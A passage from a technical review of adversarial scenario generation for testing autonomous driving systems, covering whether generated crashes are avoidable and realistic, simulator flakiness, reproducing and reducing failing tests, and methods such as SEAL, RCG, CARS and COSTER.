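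The learner normally updates its policy using the risk score, but if $\sigma$ falls below a threshold $\varepsilon$ at the current or next step, it updates the policy to raise $\sigma$ instead. A penalty averaged over the whole drive would be weaker because many ordinary moments could mask a few impossible ones.

The threshold sets how much room to escape a scenario must leave. During training, it takes eight values up to 0.35, changing every 100 drives. The learner found fewer crashes at higher thresholds, with a collision rate of 38% for thresholds between 0 and 0.1, 11% between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35.

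On the SafeBench scenarios, ScenePilot averaged a collision rate of 89%, compared with 83% for ChatScene, which uses a language model to write scenarios, and 58% for Learning to Collide. Before the last 0.8 seconds of a crash, ScenePilot also had a smaller share of physically impossible moments than ChatScene. Ruan and colleagues do not report that share for Learning to Collide.

The 89% comes from a selected set, the ten most dangerous of 3,000 training drives on each route. The tested controllers were also weak. They received only four numbers, and the only information about other traffic was whether a vehicle was in front. In a separate test on left turns, ScenePilot's scenarios made the more capable TransFuser crash in 16% of drives.

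The best evidence that the crashes were avoidable comes from retraining the tested car on ScenePilot's scenarios, which cut its crash rate from 85% to 7% on routes held out from training. A car with the same controls could therefore avoid most of these crashes. The result calls for some caution because Ruan and colleagues reported the best of several saved versions, and a version had to complete only just over 30% of the route to qualify.

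As written, the formula can give a negative score to two cars driving safely side by side in neighbouring lanes, because their gap along the road is below zero. The reported share of impossible moments therefore depends on how the code handles such cases.

### How good is a competent driver?

ScenePilot assumes that the tested car reacts instantly and can brake at 3 m/s². Other tests of avoidability assume much harder braking. *Teach-to-Crash* uses 6.5 m/s² plus a margin of 1.5 metres, and *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts objects into a car's path, allows up to 8 m/s². The table shows the distance a car needs to stop before a stationary obstacle under each set of assumptions, counting braking alone. The last row is for a human driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

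| Assumed driver | Room needed at 20 km/h | Room needed at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| ScenePilot | 5.1 m | 82 m |
| Teach-to-Crash | 3.9 m | 39 m |
| ReactBench-AD | 1.9 m | 31 m |
| Human with a one-second delay | 7.8 m | 57 m |

At 20 km/h, an obstacle six metres ahead is avoidable under all three tests, but the human driver would hit it. At 80 km/h, the human driver could stop for an obstacle 70 metres ahead, but ScenePilot's car would have to steer around it.

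Ignoring reaction time matters most when the hazard is very close. When ReactBench-AD inserted objects half a second ahead of the car, it classified only 22% of the cases in one dataset and 28% in the other as unavoidable, even though most human drivers would barely have begun to react in that time.

Teach-to-Crash counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the tested car had enough clear road to stop or at least five metres of room to the side. If a vehicle swerves into the car's lane half a second before impact, the crash still counts as avoidable because the road was clear two seconds before impact, even though the driver had no reason to brake then. The paper calls the measure a heuristic and weak evidence that a fault is correctable. The avoidable share was 40% in one experiment and 80% in another with a different speed policy for the tested car, so it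 depends on the tested car as well as the generator.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives a better definition of an avoidable crash. The tested car must repeat what it did in the original scene, without the attack, until a driver would have had time to react. The crash is avoidable if the car could then follow some path that stays on the road and avoids every collision except being hit from behind by another vehicle. The program uses the attacker's future movements to find this path, and a real driver wouldn't know those, so it also checks whether simply braking in a fixed way would have been enough.

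### Asking people what looks human

Avoidability says nothing about whether the other driver behaved like a person. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *CtRL-Sim*, asked people directly.

CtRL-Sim learns to drive from recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. At each step, it predicts a distribution over the total reward $G$ that a vehicle will earn from then on, draws a value from it, and selects an action consistent with that value. To make the driving better or worse, the user multiplies the distribution by $e^{\kappa G}$. A negative $\kappa$ makes low rewards, such as those from collisions, more likely. Setting $\kappa$ to −50 made the driving erratic and implausible.

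Rowe and colleagues compared it with CAT, which picks the adversary's path before the simulation starts. CAT selects a path that a motion predictor rates as probable and that is likely to hit the tested car. The table shows how often each adversary hit the tested car and how much its speeds, accelerations and distances to other vehicles differed from recorded driving (smaller differences are more realistic).

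| Adversary | Collisions | Difference from recorded driving |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 61% | 18.7 |
| CtRL-Sim, $\kappa = -10$ | 10% | 10.8 |
| CtRL-Sim also trained on CAT's scenarios, $\kappa = -10$ | 34% | 17.4 |

CtRL-Sim's advantage in realism almost disappeared when it learned to cause more crashes.

In the user study, 24 participants watched pairs of videos from a pool of 271. The two videos in a pair began identically, but CtRL-Sim controlled the highlighted vehicle in one and CAT controlled it in the other. Participants chose the video in which that vehicle behaved "more like a human driver". They chose CtRL-Sim 123 times and CAT 69 times, and there were 79 ties. CtRL-Sim won 64% of the comparisons that had a winner, but only 45% of all comparisons.

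Rowe and colleagues call this convincing in their text, but less conclusive than a pilot study in the caption of their results table. Each participant had 30 pairs to judge, which would make 720 judgements, and Rowe and colleagues don't explain how these became 271 results. CAT also caused more collisions, so participants may have marked it down for crashing rather than for moving unnaturally.

Both methods took their starting positions from recorded traffic, and neither is a scenario-level generator, so the study doesn't show whether people would find a configured cyclist more or less believable than one steered step by step. It suggests that an actor that responds to the tested car can look more human than one on a fixed path.

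*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares reaction times and braking in generated crashes with those in real ones. This tests whether drivers in the generated crashes behave realistically when a crash is close, a situation that recordings of ordinary traffic rarely show.

### Which approach has the easier task

Scenarios are easier to keep physically possible and likely with a set-up than with step-by-step control. The program can check a starting position once, before the drive, and the script then moves the actor in a known way. The program can also estimate from recorded traffic how common the set-up's four numbers are. For a steered pedestrian, it needs a probability for each of hundreds of successive movements, and even if each movement is likely, the whole sequence can be something nobody would do.

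Step-by-step control makes humanlike behaviour easier to achieve, because an actor must keep observing the car to hesitate or give way as people do. But the learner has to get this behaviour from recordings or a suitable reward. If it is rewarded only for collisions, it has no incentive to give way.

Neither approach ensures that a crash is avoidable. A step-level method can check for an escape route throughout the drive, as ScenePilot does, and a tester can run a careful reference driver through a configured scenario to see whether it crashes too. The published evidence doesn't show which works better. ScenePilot's comparison with Learning to Collide covers collision rates and driving scores, but not how many crashes a competent driver could have avoided.

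## Whether a failure can be reproduced

A developer can do little with a crash they cannot reproduce, even if it is realistic and avoidable. The information testers must save depends on why someone wants to reproduce the crash.

| Task | What to save |
|---|---|
| Repeat the crash on the same software | The starting state, every action the simulator applied and when, all random seeds, and the exact versions of the simulator and the driving system |
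| Rerun the test after changing the driving system | The parameter values, the script with its triggers, the rule that defines a failure, and a recording of the original crash |
| Let another team run the test | All of the above, plus the map, the vehicle models, the script's code, and either the simulator or a scenario file that other simulators can read |

The rule that defines a failure is easy to forget, but a single collision-detection setting decided the original comparison between MORLOT and random testing.

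For a step-level adversary, testers can also save the trained policy, meaning the network's weights, the code that prepares its inputs, and the seed it uses to draw actions. They don't need the policy to repeat a crash on the same software, because the recorded actions have the same effect each time in a deterministic simulation. Once the driving system changes, running the policy and replaying the recording can lead to different drives.

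### Replay by clock, by trigger or by policy

Suppose a pedestrian needs two seconds to reach the car's path and another 1.2 seconds to cross it. The car starts 100 metres from the line on which the pedestrian walks. To isolate the timing, this example assumes that the car's software fails to detect pedestrians, so the car never brakes. At 10 m/s, the car is 20 metres from the line after 8 seconds. The pedestrian sets off at that moment, and both reach the crossing point at 10 seconds.

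The developer now updates the software, and the new version drives at 9 m/s. It arrives after 100/9, or about 11.1 seconds. A pedestrian replayed by the clock still sets off at 8 seconds and enters the path 1.1 seconds before the car. A pedestrian with a 20-metre trigger sets off at 8.9 seconds and enters it only 0.2 seconds before the car. In general, the car is late by

$$\frac{D}{v} - \frac{D}{10}$$

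seconds, where $v$ is its new speed, and $D$ is 100 metres for the clock and 20 for the trigger. The trigger cuts the timing error to a fifth because the car's speed only matters over the last 20 metres. The table assumes a car 4.5 metres long.

| New speed | Replay by clock | Replay by trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | Car 2.5 s late, pedestrian already across | Car 0.5 s late, hits pedestrian |
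| 9 m/s | Car 1.1 s late, just hits pedestrian | Car 0.2 s late, hits pedestrian |
| 11 m/s | Car 0.9 s early, pedestrian crosses behind it | Car 0.2 s early, pedestrian walks into its side |

At 9 m/s the clock replay still ends in contact, but only just, because the pedestrian has already crossed 1.67 metres of the 1.8-metre-wide path when the car arrives. Below about 8.9 m/s the car misses with the clock replay, whereas the trigger still produces contact down to 6.25 m/s.

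A miss at 8 m/s would mislead the developer, because the test would pass and the update would appear to have fixed the fault even though the car still cannot detect pedestrians. A trigger can also produce a misleading pass. If the new version stops 25 metres away for some other reason, the pedestrian never moves and the test passes without checking how the car responds to a moving pedestrian. The test should therefore report whether the trigger fired.

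A live policy that had learned to meet the car could adapt fully, waiting until 9.1 seconds and entering the path just as the car arrived. The two versions of the software would then have faced different pedestrian behavior, so if only the new version crashed, the cause could be the car or the pedestrian's new timing. A saved policy is more useful for finding out whether a persistent opponent can still cause crashes, which takes many drives against each version. Even then, a low crash rate with the new version may only mean that the policy learned to exploit the old one.

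How the car fails also matters. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), a method that generates variations of a known crash, distinguishes between no failure, a different failure, and a failure with the same root cause. To tell the last two apart, it compares the new recording with the original and with evidence about the cause, such as log messages. In the pedestrian test, an updated car might brake in time and then roll into a parked van. A crash count would show no improvement, even though the developer had fixed the original fault.

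### Identical tests with different results

This arithmetic assumes that the simulator does the same thing each time. Testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nobody has changed anything.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each test ten times. Each combination had 1,000 tests, except the one with TransFuser, which had 100 because TransFuser was so slow. The table shows how many tests got different verdicts across the ten runs, first for the requirement to keep a distance from other vehicles and then for whichever requirement varied most.

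| Simulator and driving system | Distance from other vehicles | Most variable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 6% | 6% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 4% | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 74% | 74% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | Not tested | 1% |

For someone looking for collisions, the middle column matters most. TransFuser's 40% comes from staying in its lane.

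The researchers then watched videos of 40 tests with varying results. In 28 of them, the runs differed only in small ways and each looked like normal driving. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. In the remaining one, the streets disappeared from under the car, which is physically impossible. A tester therefore can't solve the problem by deleting runs that look broken.

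Flakiness also affects the search for failures. Amini and colleagues compared a random search that runs each test once with one that runs each test ten times and keeps the worst result. With Pylot, the ten-run search found 66 tests that violated the distance requirement, compared with 19 for the single-run search. With CARLA's built-in driver, they report 645 and none, respectively. This difference is hard to reconcile with the 6% in the table, because rerunning a test can reveal a new failure only if its verdict changes.

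In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each and classified 40 of them (31%) as potentially flaky. In one, the tested car and a red car met at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, the tested car got through safely, hit the red car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

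A scenario counted as flaky if its number of violations changed, so the 31% includes more than scenarios that switched between pass and fail. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions, probably because of a bug in its collision sensor.

Their follow-up study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer version of CARLA and found 96 flaky scenarios out of 220, or 44%. The scenarios were different too, so the increase does not show that CARLA has become less reliable. In one motorway scenario, another vehicle sometimes pulled ahead of the tested car before cutting in, causing a severe crash that ended the test. In other runs it cut in while still behind, and the tested car recovered from a lighter collision.

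Osikowicz and colleagues also compared recordings of the same scenario step by step. The recordings differed in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 the difference appeared within the first three sensor readings. They conclude that most of the variation begins when CARLA sets up the scene, so a more predictable set-up could make later driving much more repeatable. After 12 simulated seconds, the average similarity between two recordings had fallen below 10%. Small differences can produce such a low figure, because the measure multiplies the similarities of all the readings and commands so far. Twelve seconds contain 480 of them, so a similarity of 99.5% for each would bring the product down to 9%.

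MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was far more consistent, with no flaky scenarios out of 200 in the 2025 study and three out of 1,000 in the follow-up. At first it did not reset properly between scenarios, so Osikowicz and colleagues had to reinitialize it before each one. A test's result can therefore depend on what the simulator ran earlier, and testers rarely think to save that history.

Some researchers discard flaky tests. Amini and colleagues cite the example of *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2023), which presents SDC-Scissor, a program that predicts which lane-keeping tests are worth running. The paper's tests used BeamNG roads with no other traffic, like those in the bottom row of the table above, where the verdict changed in only 1% of tests. BeamNG produced both the highest and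 the lowest rates in that table, so the choice of simulator doesn't explain all the variation. Other road users probably add a lot of it, because a small difference in one vehicle's position can change what the next one does.

Several technical causes can make a failure hard to reproduce. A simulator runs many calculations in parallel, and they may finish in a different order each time. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Some programs schedule events by real time rather than simulated time, so the result depends on the speed of the machine. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) also reports that CARLA does not log how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed.

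None of these flakiness studies used a learned adversary. A steered actor might correct for small variations and cause the crash anyway, or might amplify them by reacting to each one. Replaying a recorded list of accelerations can't correct for them. The list of seeds that tree search produces in adaptive stress testing is even more fragile, because it reproduces the failure only if those seeds control all the randomness in the simulation.

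### How many times to run a test

When a simulator is flaky, the result of a test is a rate, such as seven crashes in ten runs. If a crash occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each run independently has a probability $p = 0.3$ of ending in the crash, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing it at least once. That chance falls to 65% when $p = 0.1$.

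The same formula limits what a developer can conclude after a fix. If the crash used to occur in 10% of runs, there would be a 35% chance of ten clean runs in a row even if the fix had done nothing. It takes 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

As a rule of thumb, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, the check takes 25 hours. They also recommend using the simulator's deterministic mode, fixing its seeds, and running any determinism tests that come with it.

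Repeating every drive ten times during training would raise Learning to Collide's total from 1,600 drives to 16,000. Testers can instead train on single runs and repeat only the crashes worth reporting, although the learner's rewards then remain noisy. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, so that testers rerun only the suspicious ones. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaky tests found, ranged from 82% to 96%.

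### Running the test in a second simulator

Repeating a test in the same simulator does not show whether a crash depends on a quirk of that simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, an evolutionary search that runs each candidate test in two simulators and favours tests in which the car does badly in both and by a similar amount.

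In tests of three lane-keeping systems on generated roads, an average of 70% of the failures MultiSim found could be reproduced across simulators, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. An older method, which searches separately in two simulators and then combines the results, reached 65%. Most of the improvement over the single-simulator search therefore came from using a second simulator. However, MultiSim found up to 3.4 times as many reproducible failures as the older method.

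A failure that appears in only one of two simulators may still be real. For example, if only one of them simulates tyre grip accurately, only that one can show a skid.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines a detailed simulator, CARLA, with a fast, simple one. One of its tests closely resembles the pedestrian example and has three parameters: the car's speed, the trigger distance and the pedestrian's walking speed. In CARLA, the driving software has to detect the pedestrian from lidar data. In the simple simulator it receives the exact position, so a test that fails in CARLA because the software doesn't detect the pedestrian may pass there.

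SimFusion learns to predict when a simple simulator and a detailed one will agree, and runs those tests in the simple one. Compared with a search using only the detailed simulator, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures that were confirmed in the detailed simulator across three driving scenarios, with 31% fewer detailed runs.

A steering policy is harder to transfer between simulators than three numbers and a short script, because it needs the same inputs, the same step length and a vehicle that responds to its commands in the same way.

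### Reducing a failing test to its necessary parts

A generated crash scenario often contains vehicles and events that did not contribute to the crash. *Delta debugging*, a method that Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for ordinary software, removes them automatically. It splits the failing input into parts, runs the test with some of the parts missing, and keeps any smaller version that still causes the failure. It stops when removing any single remaining part would make the failure disappear.

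On a flaky simulator, one run can't settle whether a part was necessary. If the crash disappears, the method may have removed its cause, or the crash may simply not have happened that time. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, therefore judge each reduction statistically:

1. They run the original test 30 times, group similar failures, and choose the most common group as the target.
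2. They cut everything after the moment of failure.
3. They start the test halfway through what remains. If the target failure still occurs, they halve it again. If not, they restore some of what they removed.
4. They accept a shorter test only if repeated runs produce the same kind of failure, with a similar enough frequency and similar measurements.

For example, a small rover passes 20 waypoints and leaves its track at the 17th. The program drops the last three waypoints, then starts the rover at the 9th and again at the 13th, and the rover leaves the track both times. When it starts at the 15th, the rover stays on the track, so the program goes back to the 14th, which leaves four waypoints.

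Running every candidate thirty times takes a long time. A faster version tries reductions speculatively, stores the intermediate results, and does the full set of runs only when necessary. If a reduction then fails the check, the method returns to an earlier one.

Valle and colleagues tested these methods on lift scheduling, the rover and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the rover's three circuits and above 80% on the third. Random differences have less time to build up in a shorter test. Part of the gain may also come from selection, because the method rejects shortened tests that fail too rarely.

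They did not test cars. A car is harder to start in the middle of a drive because it needs the right speed, and its software may need to remember a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a tool that could help. It saves the exact internal state of one module of the driving software at the moment of failure and replays it in a debugger, where a developer can step through the code line by line.

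How easily a driving test can be reduced depends on how the testers stored it. A set-up that specifies only a cyclist's position, orientation and trigger distance has nothing left to remove. A larger set-up, such as one that also includes rain and a parked van, is still simple to reduce, because a tester can remove the rain and the van and reset each value to its default, one at a time.

In-drive configuration also produces tests that can be split into separate changes. A typical DeepQTest crash follows three or four changes. Four changes have only 14 smaller combinations, not counting the empty one, so trying each 30 times would take 420 drives. In AVASTRA's crash with the two box trucks, a tester could remove the red truck to find out whether Apollo still hits the green one. The tester should trigger the remaining changes by the car's position rather than by the clock, because removing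 the red truck could otherwise make the car arrive earlier and miss the green one.

A list of accelerations is much harder to reduce. If a tester sets one entry of 2 m/s², lasting a tenth of a second, to zero, the pedestrian is 0.2 m/s slower for the rest of the drive and 0.6 metres behind after three seconds. That may be enough to prevent the crash, so nearly every entry will seem necessary. A better method is to divide the movement into phases and replace each with a simple command. The pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb then takes six numbers to describe instead of about 100 entries.

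A tester has to record a policy's crash before reducing it, because removing parts of a neural network doesn't remove events from the crash. If the policy controls several vehicles, the tester can leave out one at a time. The others should follow their recorded paths, because live policies might react to the missing vehicle and cause a different crash.

### LGSVL and the DeepCollision results

To repeat an experiment, another team also needs a working simulator. DeepCollision, DeepQTest and AVASTRA all used LGSVL, also known as SVL. In *SensoDat*, Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) list SVL among popular simulators that are no longer developed or are rarely updated. They chose BeamNG for their dataset of driving tests partly because it was still being actively developed.

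An unmaintained simulator can still run, as LGSVL did when Nguyen and colleagues reran DeepCollision in it for their 2024 paper. But a team starting now needs an old copy of LGSVL with its maps and vehicle models, a matching version of Apollo, and the software that connects the two. It may also need an older operating system or graphics driver. The trained DeepCollision model is not enough by itself, because its actions are web requests that only a compatible simulator can carry out.

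The team could instead rebuild DeepCollision's requests in a maintained simulator. They would probably have to retrain the learner, since fog, braking and traffic would all behave somewhat differently. If the rebuilt version caused more crashes than random choice, that would support the method's general claim but would not confirm the original collision counts. A different result could be due to the new simulator.

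### Exporting a test to a standard format

A standard scenario file makes a test less dependent on one simulator. The best-known format is OpenSCENARIO, from the standards organization ASAM. Its XML version lists the road users, their starting positions and speeds, and a series of events, each with a starting condition and an action. The road layout is in a separate file, usually in the related OpenDRIVE format.

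Learning to Collide's output fits this structure well. The position and orientation become the cyclist's starting state, and the trigger distance becomes a condition on the distance between the cyclist and the tested car. The file must also include the cyclist's speed, which the script would otherwise supply. Changes during the drive, such as fog or a new vehicle, become further events. A crash recorded under step-by-step control becomes a path with a time for each point, so it is replayed by the clock.

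Small differences in definition can still change the outcome. OpenSCENARIO can measure the distance between two road users either between their nearest surfaces or between fixed reference points. A vehicle's reference point is at its rear axle, about 3.6 metres behind the front bumper on a typical car. If one team measures the 20-metre trigger from the bumper and another from the axle, the second team's pedestrian sets off 0.36 seconds later when the car is travelling at 10 m/s. This error is larger than the one caused by slowing the car to 9 m/s.

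Simulators also support different parts of the standard, so the receiving team should replay the file and compare the result with the original recording. The errors that adaptive stress testing adds to the car's sensor readings would need a custom extension.

An OpenSCENARIO file can assign an external controller to a vehicle, but the format does not standardize the neural network inside that controller or the inputs the network expects. A team that wants to share a live adversary must therefore send the controller program along with the file.

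## Combining a chosen set-up with control during the drive

A tester can choose a set-up and also control an actor during the drive, as Dynasto does with its genetic algorithm and reinforcement learner. A learner that can place a pedestrian at the kerb does not have to learn how to make the pedestrian walk there and stop. If it can also react during the drive, it can time the pedestrian's last step to the car's approach. Other designs divide these decisions differently, and only some have evidence that both parts are needed.

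### Building a scenario from edits

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, start with an existing traffic scene and train a learner to edit it. At each turn the learner takes one of five actions:

- shift an existing actor's path;
- give an existing actor a new path;
- add a vehicle, with a position and a path;
- block a patch of road, as a parked vehicle or a building site would;
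- stop editing.

All of these edits happen before the drive, unlike DeepCollision's changes. The actors then follow their edited paths, so the learner makes no decisions during the drive. Editing lets the number of actors vary between scenarios, whereas Learning to Collide always outputs four numbers. The learner can also revise an actor it added earlier.

One edit can prepare for another, as when a vehicle added in the next lane blocks an escape route. A reward based on distance would not count this as progress if the added vehicle is no closer to the tested car than the existing traffic. Liu and colleagues instead take a fixed list of driving plans, such as going straight or changing lane, and count how many would avoid a collision. The learner receives a higher reward when fewer plans are safe, but a penalty when none are. It receives this reward only when it stops editing. After each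 edit, it also receives a smaller reward or penalty depending on how closely the edit resembles recorded traffic.

The program can count safe plans without running the tested car. This saves simulated drives, but the editor learns only which scenes leave few safe plans, not where a particular driving system is weak. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) describes GOOSE, which does run the tested car. Its learner adjusts the curve of another vehicle's path, observes a complete drive, and adjusts the curve again. Each edit requires a drive, but the learner sees how the tested car responded.

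Two driving policies crashed in an average of 7.8% of the scenarios produced by Liu and colleagues' editor and 4.3% of those produced by STRIVE, which changes only the paths of existing actors. All the rates are low, partly because the comparison left out the step in which STRIVE discards scenes unlikely to produce a crash. The editor's rate was 3.2% when it could not add vehicles or replace paths and did not use the count of safe plans. Allowing it to add vehicles raised the rate to 5.6%, also allowing it to replace paths raised it to 7.1%, and including the count of safe plans raised it to 7.8%.

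These results show that a wider choice of edits helps, but not whether editing step by step is better than choosing all the changes at once. Because no actor reacts during the drive, the results also can't show what live control would add.

In *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a DQN to make up to 18 edits per scenario. Each edit raises or lowers the distance to another object, the object's visibility or its relative speed. The project runs Apollo on Hongqi electric cars, but the DQN works only in simulation. After 2,000 training episodes, it reached a "reviewable" state in 99.83% of test episodes, compared with 5.17% for random sampling.

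That result is much weaker than it sounds, because a tester who knows the limits for a reviewable state can pick values inside them. The distance had to be between 8 and 20 metres, the visibility setting between 0.30 and 0.85, and the relative speed at most 3.3 m/s, with no other constraint broken. The measure doesn't count crashes or depend on how Apollo drives. Cheng and colleagues call the experiment a reduced pilot and leave their three full tasks for later, so any benefit for finding failures is unproven.

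### A path first, then manoeuvres

SEAL combines advance planning with live control. It starts from a few seconds of recorded traffic in which one vehicle will be the adversary. Before the drive, a motion predictor proposes 32 eight-second paths for that vehicle, and SEAL picks one. During the drive, the vehicle follows this path exactly until shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger. It then switches to learned manoeuvres, such as cutting in or braking hard, and uses the rest of the path only as a guide.

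Each manoeuvre lasts ten steps, or one second. Over eight seconds, an adversary would choose at most eight manoeuvres instead of 80 separate steering and acceleration commands. It can still react within a manoeuvre, because a network converts the manoeuvre into commands at every step based on what the vehicle observes.

Stoler and colleagues took the manoeuvres from recordings of simulated traffic, which they cut into short segments. They separated the segments that led to a collision or near miss from those that avoided one, and the adversary draws on the dangerous group. The adversary learns from examples, and they describe no reward for it. They do use reinforcement learning to train the car it drives against.

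To choose the path, SEAL predicts two scores for each candidate:

$$f_{\text{coll}} = e^{-d/8}, \qquad f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - e^{-D/8}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest distance between the two vehicles. $D$ measures how much the tested car changes its behaviour, by adding up the distance between its positions in this drive and the previous one over all steps. With distances in metres, a two-metre miss gives $f_{\text{coll}} = 0.78$. If the adversary displaces the car by one metre for one second, $D$ is 10 and $f_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.71. Forcing the car to swerve can therefore count almost as much as nearly hitting it. SEAL averages the predictions over up to five earlier drives and picks the path with the highest sum.

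In one example, the adversary slowed down to let the tested car catch up, then moved away at the last moment. In the same scene, CAT, which also picks a path in advance but cannot react, stopped and turned straight into the car.

Stoler and colleagues removed parts of SEAL one at a time and measured how well cars drove after training on its scenarios. The full method did best in all five tests. Cars did worse after training against an adversary that either followed its chosen path to the end or used manoeuvres from the start. Both stages therefore helped with training, but scenarios that are good for training do not necessarily reveal more failures.

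### What reacting adds

A later paper by some of the same researchers allows a closer comparison. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rule that picks the path in both CAT and SEAL. The new rule keeps the six candidate paths that come closest to the tested car, then picks the one most similar to known unsafe driving. The researchers refined the similarity measure using 385 vehicle and cyclist paths from videos of real crashes.

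The middle columns of the table describe the generated scenarios. The last column gives the average success rate of cars trained on them, over seven kinds of test.

| Rule for picking the path | Adversary during the drive | Tested cars that finished | Difference from recorded accelerations | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT's own | Fixed path | 32.1% | 0.291 | 36.8% |
| SEAL's own | Learned manoeuvres | 33.2% | 0.160 | 39.8% |
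| Similarity to unsafe driving | Fixed path | 39.2% | 0.281 | 40.4% |
| Similarity to unsafe driving | Learned manoeuvres | 39.1% | 0.117 | 42.8% |

The bottom two rows use nearly the same rule, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of letting the adversary react. The tested cars finished equally often either way, so reacting didn't lead to more failures, but it made the accelerations much more realistic and improved training by 2.4 percentage points.

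The training gain is also uncertain. In the individual tests, the standard deviation between training runs was 2 to 7 points, and the two versions compared each path with a different number of known examples. The cars also finished only 55.5% of the ordinary recorded scenes, so many of the failures in the table may have had little to do with the adversary. Reacting could matter more against a car that rarely fails by itself.

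### Choosing the adversary during the drive

SEAL uses the same adversary throughout a drive. That vehicle may turn off or fall behind while another one, which the program never considered, comes dangerously close. CARS, the method in Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, can switch adversaries during the drive. It starts from a scene in recorded traffic and uses the same trained network to control whichever vehicle it selects.

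Every tenth of a second, a classifier scores all surrounding vehicles using 13 measurements, such as distance, closing speed and time to collision. If a new vehicle has the highest score for five steps in a row, it becomes the adversary, and the old one returns to ordinary driving. This rule prevents a brief change in the traffic from causing a switch, but it delays each switch by half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres.

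The classifier learns from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning is used only to teach the driving network, a diffusion model that plans two seconds of movement, to approach and hit the tested car.

Xiao and colleagues checked the classifier on 135 labelled pairs, each a tested car and its adversary, from 62 scenes. It ranked the labelled adversary first in 83.0% of cases, in the top three in 97.8% and in the top five in 99.3%. CARS controls only one vehicle at a time, so the 83.0% figure is more relevant than the top-three figure, which they emphasize because several vehicles in a scene may be plausible threats. Both figures measure agreement with a label, and a different vehicle might have caused a crash just as well.

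CARS produced 408 collisions in scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of city driving. To decide who was responsible, the program replayed each adversary's movement with a reference driver in place of the tested car's own. This reference driver, based on a United Nations regulation, stays on the car's original path, reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². It avoided 88.7% of the collisions, which Xiao and colleagues therefore attribute to the tested car. The figure for the best competing method was 44.8%. With a reference driver based on Japanese industry guidelines, the figure for CARS was 79.7%.

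The result also depends on the traffic. At roundabouts, where CARS had no training, the original reference driver avoided only 57.5% of collisions, partly because a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a collision there.

Xiao and colleagues describe their training objective as aware of responsibility, but no term in their printed reward depends on the reference driver. The terms reward approaching and hitting the car, and penalize taking too long. As described, the program checks responsibility only after the crash, whereas Ruan and colleagues' method checks for an escape route at every step.

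The full network represents the adversary's possible movements with a mixture of eight Gaussians. The only ablation replaced this mixture with a single Gaussian. The share of collisions attributed to the tested car then fell from 88.7% to 45.2%, and their number fell from 362 to 28. The adversary also exceeded limits on acceleration or jerk in 27% of time steps, up from 0.04%.

Nobody ran CARS with the adversary fixed from the start, so the benefit of switching is unproven. It may be small, because only 12% to 16% of drives involved a switch. The rest would have been the same if the adversary had been fixed as the classifier's first choice.

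### Starting from the crash

COSTER, the method in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026), fixes the end of the scenario and works backwards. It first creates a *collision snapshot*, in which a new vehicle touches the target car at a chosen moment of a recorded drive. A second model then generates the movement that could have brought the vehicle there, one step at a time, back to the start. COSTER is a generative model trained on ordinary traffic, without reinforcement learning.

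COSTER chooses the moment by predicting what speeds a vehicle near the car might have at each point in the recording and taking the point where the prediction is most uncertain. Kim and Choi acknowledge that this can miss dangers in steady, predictable traffic. COSTER then places the new vehicle where traffic is most likely to be and slides it towards the car until they touch.

COSTER adds a new vehicle, so it doesn't need a suitable one already nearby. It could create a collision in 74.1% of recorded scenes, compared with 8.7% for SEAL and 8.9% for CAT. The variety of collisions depends on the chosen moment. When Kim and Choi picked the moment at random, the spread of contact points around the car fell from 86 to 70 degrees.

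They also swapped each stage with its counterpart from Adv-BMT, an earlier method that works backwards from a randomly placed vehicle.

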